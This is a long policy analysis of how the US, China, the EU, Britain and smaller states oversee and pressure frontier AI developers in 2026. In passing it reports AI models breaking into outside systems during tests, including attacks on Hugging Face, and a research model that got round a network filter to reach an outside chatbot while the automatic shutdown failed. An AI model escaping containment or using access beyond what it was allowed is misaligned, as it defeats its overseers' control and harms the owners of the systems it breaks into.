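The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under one section of the order, and a later section preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export law ten days later, it did not break the order's terms, but it made the order's use of the word "voluntary" less credible.

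Trump probably could not have made the review compulsory. The order cites no act of Congress that would allow it, and Just Security expects courts would quickly block a licensing system that Congress had not authorized. The government therefore needed developers to agree.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials showed the finished or nearly finished framework to companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether developers may share a covered model with foreign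 governments.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed on it, who told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*) that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. A mix of officials carries out the review, with no single office in charge. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

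Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, but the government normally sees a model only after training and perhaps months of internal use. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which most regulation does not address. The phrase could also refer to government employees, and it is impossible to tell without the text.

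The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion makes sense for models already released, because nobody can recall published weights, but not for unreleased ones. It also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, though their developers were unlikely to submit them voluntarily to an American intelligence agency.

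Not all American companies that publish their weights welcome the exemption. Nolan reports that some expect customers to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

### OpenAI's limited release in June

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, five weeks before the framework was due. It had planned to open them to everyone but released them only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said it was "at the request of the US government".

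OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI says it sent officials names and they gave feedback. Whether that amounts to approval depends on what OpenAI would have done if officials had objected to a name, but it is hard to imagine the company ignoring them.

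OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the delay. The company said the strongest model, Sol, had not reached the level of cyber ability it classes as critical. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI released the models generally on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

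The government got OpenAI, a leading developer, to hold back a finished product for 13 days and influenced who could use it in the meantime, without issuing an order. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default".

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI must have been influenced by what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This seems very likely, since OpenAI had just watched its rival lose every customer of its best products and would not have needed an official to spell out the risk. However, OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It wanted to help design a "repeatable process for future model releases", and one of its executives had said it would push for mandatory evaluations. It might have accepted a short delay even if Commerce had never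 restricted Anthropic's models. The case is doubtful under the refusal test, because OpenAI had good reason to fear a threat but none is publicly known.

Other developers have since cooperated without any public dispute. Forlini reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. Ropes & Gray had already warned in June that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards that everyone expects companies to meet. Levi and colleagues add that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

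### Gold Eagle and the choice of early users

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry use frontier models to find weaknesses in software and coordinate repairs. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Three days later, CNBC reported that the programme would also decide which companies could use new models early. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen these users themselves. Anthropic offered Mythos to selected cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC's sources said the companies would now need government approval for their partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

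The White House denied it. Quartz quoted an official as saying that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The public evidence therefore consists of claims from anonymous sources and an anonymous denial. The executive order does not settle the matter. It assigns software weaknesses to the clearinghouse and separately provides for developers and the government to choose trusted partners together. Giving the government a say over partner lists would be consistent with the order, but requiring approval would not.

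Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have no legal power to veto a partner, and companies may still check every name with them, as OpenAI did in June. A case in which a developer added a partner that officials opposed would make this easier to judge, but none is publicly known. If the report is right, the government can now direct developers to some extent as well as delay them, because choosing the early users of a hacking tool determines whose systems get protected first.

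### The White House Accord

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers are supposed to have:

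- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
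- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

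The accord is meant to cover more of a model's development and use than the June review does, because monitoring would begin during training. But the reports go to the company's board, not to the government, so officials who want to know what a developer has found still have to ask or rely on another law.

The companies probably did not need much pressure to sign. Refusing would have embarrassed a chief executive invited to sit with the president, and signing committed the companies to little, since a short document can't specify how good the controls must be or what an auditor must examine. Other laws might still make the promises partly enforceable, depending on what a company publishes after signing. A developer that copied them into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 could face a fine for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against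 companies that deceive consumers, might also investigate a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force and Michael's warning

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the FTC lead it, and the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks are members. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is therefore due in February 2027.

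The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No general federal law backed this demand.

Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force and handles its relations with developers and their incident reports. The day after the task force's first full meeting, an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said yes, and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. The Information first reported this in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

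Emil Michael gave the example of Anthropic, which he said refused to withdraw a model after the government learned of a way around its safeguards, and was under export controls within two hours. "I think you can count on this administration, this president to act with urgency," he said (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

This is the clearest of the four cases, because the official responsible for the government's relations with developers named a punishment for companies that don't cooperate and pointed to a company that had already received it. A developer that joins the review now can't be sure it could refuse without consequences. Michael was also asked about cooperation in general, so a developer's lawyers would have to assume the threat covers any refusal to cooperate. He might answer that he meant only a "real issue", such as a dangerous model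 already on the market, and not a refusal to take a routine test, which would be a sensible limit.

### When official pressure is unlawful

American courts have long dealt with veiled threats, mostly in disputes about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission told book distributors in writing which publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because it worked as informal censorship.

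The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten government action to punish or suppress the group's speech. However, an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

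To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's words and tone, at whether the official has power over the company, at whether the company felt threatened, and at whether anyone mentioned consequences. The evidence on OpenAI's limited release is mixed:

| Factor | Points towards coercion | Points towards persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Officials asked OpenAI to change a launch it had already planned | OpenAI called it a request |
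| Power over the company | Commerce had just shut off a competitor's models | Commerce's legal power over such models was doubtful |
| How the company took it | Altman called it "bad news" | OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary |
| Mention of consequences | None publicly known, though OpenAI knew about Anthropic | No known threat against OpenAI |

A court might find coercion on these facts, but it probably would not find a First Amendment violation. Officials seem to have worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer networks, not about any opinion that OpenAI or the model expressed. Anthropic's successful retaliation claim in California, by contrast, concerned its public criticism of the government. Pressure unrelated to speech is much harder to challenge under these cases.

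It is also unclear who would sue. OpenAI had agreed to the delay and wanted a good relationship with the government. A customer who lost 13 days of access would have difficulty suing because of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In that case, two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no right to sue for an order against the officials, because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them again. An OpenAI customer could prove the cause more easily, since Altman announced it. But the customer would still need to show that another delay was likely, and the models became available before most judges could have held a hearing.

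Michael's warning could change the result in a later case. If a developer now delays a launch because officials ask it to, its lawyers can cite a public statement that names the consequences of refusing. They would still need to show a connection to speech, or argue that the government had exceeded its powers under some other law.

An open licensing system might protect developers better than informal requests do. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state that required approval for films had to decide quickly and, if it wanted to forbid a film, go to court itself and prove its case. If courts treated AI models as speech, a licensing law would have to include similar safeguards, which informal requests lack.

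### Speed against secrecy

The best argument for informal pressure is its speed. OpenAI limited its release 24 days after Trump signed the order, while a new law could easily have taken years and might have set a threshold that was already out of date when it took effect. Officials can also adjust what they ask for as they learn. The James Madison Institute argues that developers could give CAISI their most capable models a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and prepare a response without new legal authority. If a model can find security holes in hospital software, those weeks could be very valuable for repairing them.

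Most objections are that officials may abuse this freedom or use it badly. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. This is a problem for safety as well as fairness, since a developer can't build the safeguards officials want if officials haven't decided what those are.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the cyber test could help developers train their models to do misleadingly well or badly on it, and might show attackers what to look for. The case for keeping the definition of a covered model or the criteria for trusted partners secret seems much weaker. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government decide who may enter the market.

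The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes two ways a president could abuse the arrangement. The president could make one political party a trusted partner before an election but not the other, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Neither is known to have happened, but an unpublished list of partners would make such favouritism hard to detect. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing", so the criticism does not come only from Trump's political opponents.

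Just Security warns that the largest developers may like this system. They helped design the framework, they can reach officials directly, and a secret process makes it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. If that is right, their lack of public protest is weak evidence that the system is harmless. The government's influence would also come partly from giving these companies an advantage, which might make officials reluctant to confront them later.

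The government could meet most of these objections without giving up much speed. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Officials could then act as quickly as Commerce did in June, and a judge could review the decision afterwards. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency, where, she argues, people can see and question it. Congress has not passed it, so developers still have to decide how to respond to requests without knowing what would happen if they refused.

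## China, Europe, Britain and states without leading developers

Many American laws apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, largely because the companies, most of their staff and most of their data centres are in the United States. Other governments have less leverage. China has serious developers of its own but still wants foreign chips. The European Union has about 450 million people whom developers want as customers, but its own developers, such as France's Mistral, are some way behind the leaders. Britain has a skilled testing institute and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, whose owner is American. Most other states' only leverage is access to their markets.

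### Approval before release in China

Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening it to the mainland public. Officials test the model themselves, and in practice the company can't launch until the regulator accepts the filing.

A Chinese national standard sets the pass marks. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so it can't pass by refusing everything. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

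This gives China stronger legal control over public release than the United States has, and it affects training too. Under the standard, developers should discard a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. But most of the risks it lists concern speech, starting with content that threatens the socialist system, so a model that handled political questions correctly might well pass even if it could break into a power company's network.

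The rules also don't apply to models that aren't offered to the mainland public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing anything. Others can sometimes remove the censorship once the weights are public. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and within about a month the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer political questions that the original avoided.

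### State shares, party committees and travel permits

In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Like the American golden share in U.S. Steel, these "special management shares" are valuable for the rights attached to them. They began as a way to supervise online media, and it is unclear whether the state-appointed directors have any say over AI research.

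Local governments have invested much larger sums in some developers. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, took money from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025. Cities like these usually invest to bring in jobs and build a local technology industry, rather than to control a model. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund and became a leading developer without that kind of investment.

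The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with three or more party members, and company law obliges the firm to support it. A party committee in a private company can't legally overrule the board, but executives know that it reports to people who can create problems for them. Outsiders rarely learn what these committees ask for, so neither their existence nor a lack of public disputes shows how much control the party has over a company.

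Control over staff is easier to see. Since early 2026 Chinese authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) in *Побоюються витоку технологій*. In September officials began telling some executives at AI and chip companies that their spouses and children would also need Beijing's permission, even for short trips abroad.

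A public rule now supports these private instructions. Since September 15, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving China if they break the regulations on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the offences are vague and nobody will know how far the rule goes until officials apply it.

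An American developer can lose its foreign researchers to an export order, but the US government has no comparable way to stop an American engineer from taking a job in London. China's travel limits are therefore a strong way to keep knowledge in the country, though they don't determine what the engineers build.

### Instructions on foreign chips

China restricts its companies' purchases of advanced American chips, in addition to the limits the United States places on selling them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In September it told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Officials relaxed the restrictions in January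 2026, when they reportedly gave some large companies conditional approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

These instructions affect training because developers need large numbers of good chips. But one case, if reported accurately, suggests that officials don't always get the result they want. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but ran into persistent technical problems even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

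### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is a start-up whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports on its own. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it laid off its staff in China and became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after Meta's deal with Manus became public. In the spring of 2026 they ordered Meta to reverse it on national security grounds. Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* attributes the order to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it followed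 the order.

By mid-June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On August 11 Manus announced that it was returning to independence and would delete data that some users had created since the purchase. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run China Daily, calls this a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal. The founders are back in charge, but the company's future ownership is not settled. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent, a Chinese technology group, the largest shareholder.

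China took less than eight months to separate Meta from a company legally based in Singapore, while the United States took almost six years to remove Suirui from control of Jupiter Systems, an American company. China's leverage probably came from outside the deal. The company's founders are Chinese, and advertisers based in China provide roughly a tenth of Meta's revenue.

But Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so the case is about who may own Chinese talent and technology. It offers little evidence that Beijing can direct how anyone trains a frontier model. Beijing's restrictions may also encourage the departures it wants to prevent. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg concluded that the restrictions may force specialists with global ambitions to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

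### Commercial motives under state control

Chinese developers still behave much like companies that want customers and profits. They rented Nvidia chips abroad when they couldn't buy them at home. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Manus's founders moved to Singapore and sold to an American company. InternetUA cites reporting that in September the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, two of China's best-known developers were quietly relying on an American competitor's product, which the Chinese government is unlikely to have ordered.

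The Chinese state could presumably still order DeepSeek to end a training run, given what it did to Ant Group, a financial technology company. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due and shortly after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. No order to end a training run is publicly known. The government seems to want its developers to catch up with the Americans, so for now its aims and theirs mostly coincide, which makes it hard to tell whether the developers are obeying the government or following their own interests.

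### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based. All such developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold, so the Commission might hear of a model before its training ends.

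The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

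A code of practice from July 2025 details how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to send the Commission a report on a model's risks before its release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The second promise fills a gap in the American state laws on stolen weights.

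### Brussels' powers over a model

These duties applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until exactly a year later. (Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into line.) The Commission works through its AI Office, which now has four main powers:

- It can demand documents and other information, under European Commission's *Article 91*, and set a deadline.
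- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to ask for access to the model and its source code.
- It can tell a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", in the words of European Commission's *Article 93*.
- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

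The act calls the orders to reduce risks or withdraw a model "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be around $390 million. That would not ruin the company, but its directors would take it seriously, and it is far more than the maximum for a single violation under any of the American state laws.

The European Commission may soon be able to inspect model weights and the computers that host them. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would allow this.

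A later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

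### The first use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

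In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not yet fined a developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model.

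The inquiry could fail because the act may not cover models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

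The Commission would have a stronger case if the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe, because the duty to manage a model's risks would then clearly apply. It could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent loose on Hugging Face's servers was operating in such conditions. That argument looks weak, because in the act that phrase refers to planned trials of a product. If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers over models on sale but hardly any over the stage at which the summer's break-ins happened.

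Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare reports. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs its own means of checking, for example, how much computing power they used.

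The Commission may also be unwilling to withdraw a leading model from the market. European companies that had built products on it would suffer at once, and President Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The developer would lose revenue too, so each side could hurt the other. Some developers have already held products back from Europe. Meta, for example, declined to release a new kind of Llama model there in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

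The threat of an EU order could change what developers do, even if the EU never issues one. Training a separate model for Europe is expensive, so a developer that adds a safeguard to satisfy Brussels may well keep it everywhere. This is probably the EU's best way to influence what American companies train, although outsiders will find it hard to tell which changes the EU caused and which the companies wanted to make anyway.

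### Britain's access by agreement

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. No British law requires developers to allow this. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before and after release, but they signed nothing binding. Five months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute any access before a launch. By the end of 2024, the institute had worked with its American counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

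In return, the companies get help finding weaknesses in their safeguards from testers with technical skill and access to secret knowledge about weapons. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed problems the institute found. The institute achieved this without the power to fine, and companies may share more with testers who can't punish them for what they find.

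This arrangement is about as voluntary as any between a state and a developer, judged by what happens to a company that refuses. Because it is voluntary, the institute could only object and warn ministers if a developer released a model that the institute had found could help a novice make nerve gas. The institute may not even keep the access it has, since Washington's order in June 2026 cut it off from models it was testing.

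Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. Such a law could apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. Google could still move sensitive work to California, where its parent company is based.

Britain has some broader powers in the meantime. A 2021 law on investment and national security lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies, but Google bought DeepMind seven years before it was passed. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service, but the law it enforces protects users from illegal content and was not designed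 for AI models with dangerous abilities.

### What a national block can achieve

A state without a leading developer can still keep a product from its own people, and Italy was the first to do so. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The service returned four weeks later, sooner than a court case would have ended, after OpenAI had explained its use of personal data more clearly, let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and added an age check.

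DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the same authority asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the authority ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. It got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February 2025, and the app came back in late April after the company changed its privacy practices.

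Indonesia and Malaysia responded to the Grok images by blocking the chatbot in January 2026, and restored access within weeks, once X had promised safeguards. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, Help Net Security reports. Blocking was faster than investigating, and a country can lift a block as soon as the company offers something in return.

In each successful case, the government asked for changes that were easy for the developer to make, such as a privacy notice or an image filter. If Malaysia demanded that developers retrain their best models or delay their next ones, most would probably leave the Malaysian market. A block also works only on a hosted service. While Italians could not download DeepSeek's app, anyone in Italy with suitable computers could still download the model's weights.

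A few states without a leading developer control technology that all developers need. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, the home of TSMC, put Huawei on its own export control list in June 2025. In principle, either could cause American developers serious trouble, but both seem very unlikely to try because they depend on the United States for their security.

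### Four kinds of control compared

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| | Know | Stop | Direct | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Tests models before public release; little is known about its view of internal use | Can refuse a release, undo a foreign takeover and keep staff at home | Content rules affect training; instructions on chips have mixed results | Small special stakes and larger local investments, but not in every developer |
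| European Union | Can demand documents and test models, with a small staff | Can order a model off the EU market, but has not done so | Can demand safeguards, but has not done so | No stake in a leading developer |
| Britain | Tests many models early, if developers agree | No power specific to frontier models | Developers often fix what it finds, by choice | No stake, but can review takeovers |
| States without leading developers | Mostly what companies publish or tell privacy regulators | Can block a service locally, but not downloaded weights | Can trade access for cheap changes | Wealth funds can buy shares, usually without control |

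Among these governments, only China has jurisdiction over a frontier developer, its staff and many of its data centres, so only China could plausibly halt a frontier training run by itself. If the European Commission ordered an American model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer could still run it in the United States and train its successor.

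## Decisions that developers still make alone

A developer can start a frontier training run without approval from any American official. Its executives also decide whether staff may use a model before its release, whether the model may help with AI research, and whether to publish its weights. State laws require reports on some of these decisions.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. A model that reaches the framework's "Critical" level of risk needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI wrote the framework, judges when a model has reached that level, and can change the rules.

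California has some limited influence over this process. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 only after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Bonta could presumably go to court if OpenAI abolished the committee, but the committee is part of OpenAI, so the company still reviews its own models.

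### Internal use, AI research and published weights

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI itself decided to start the trial, and then to pause access to the model because it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught.

California and EU law have some bearing on internal use, but OpenAI reads them narrowly. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the process for assessing risks under these laws covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. A model that sped up OpenAI's research without evading oversight might fall outside that process. No American law limits how much of a developer's research its models may do.

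The federal government has never required American developers to get permission to publish weights, and even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight models twice, the second time for more safety tests, and published them in August. The company made these decisions itself, although such choices affect other people. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes security experts' warnings that open models would be able to carry out attacks like the Hugging Face breach within months. But Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the breach because the safety filters on leading closed models blocked its analysis of the attack commands, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

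### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

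OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company's framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

The second pause came after a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter on September 20 and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A government order to halt the run would have depended on the same people and faulty automatic shutdown. OpenAI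 has since built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI announced the pause in training on September 25 and resumed on October 1. Before it resumed, teams of AI agents tried to break out of its restricted environments and exposed flaws for it to fix (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

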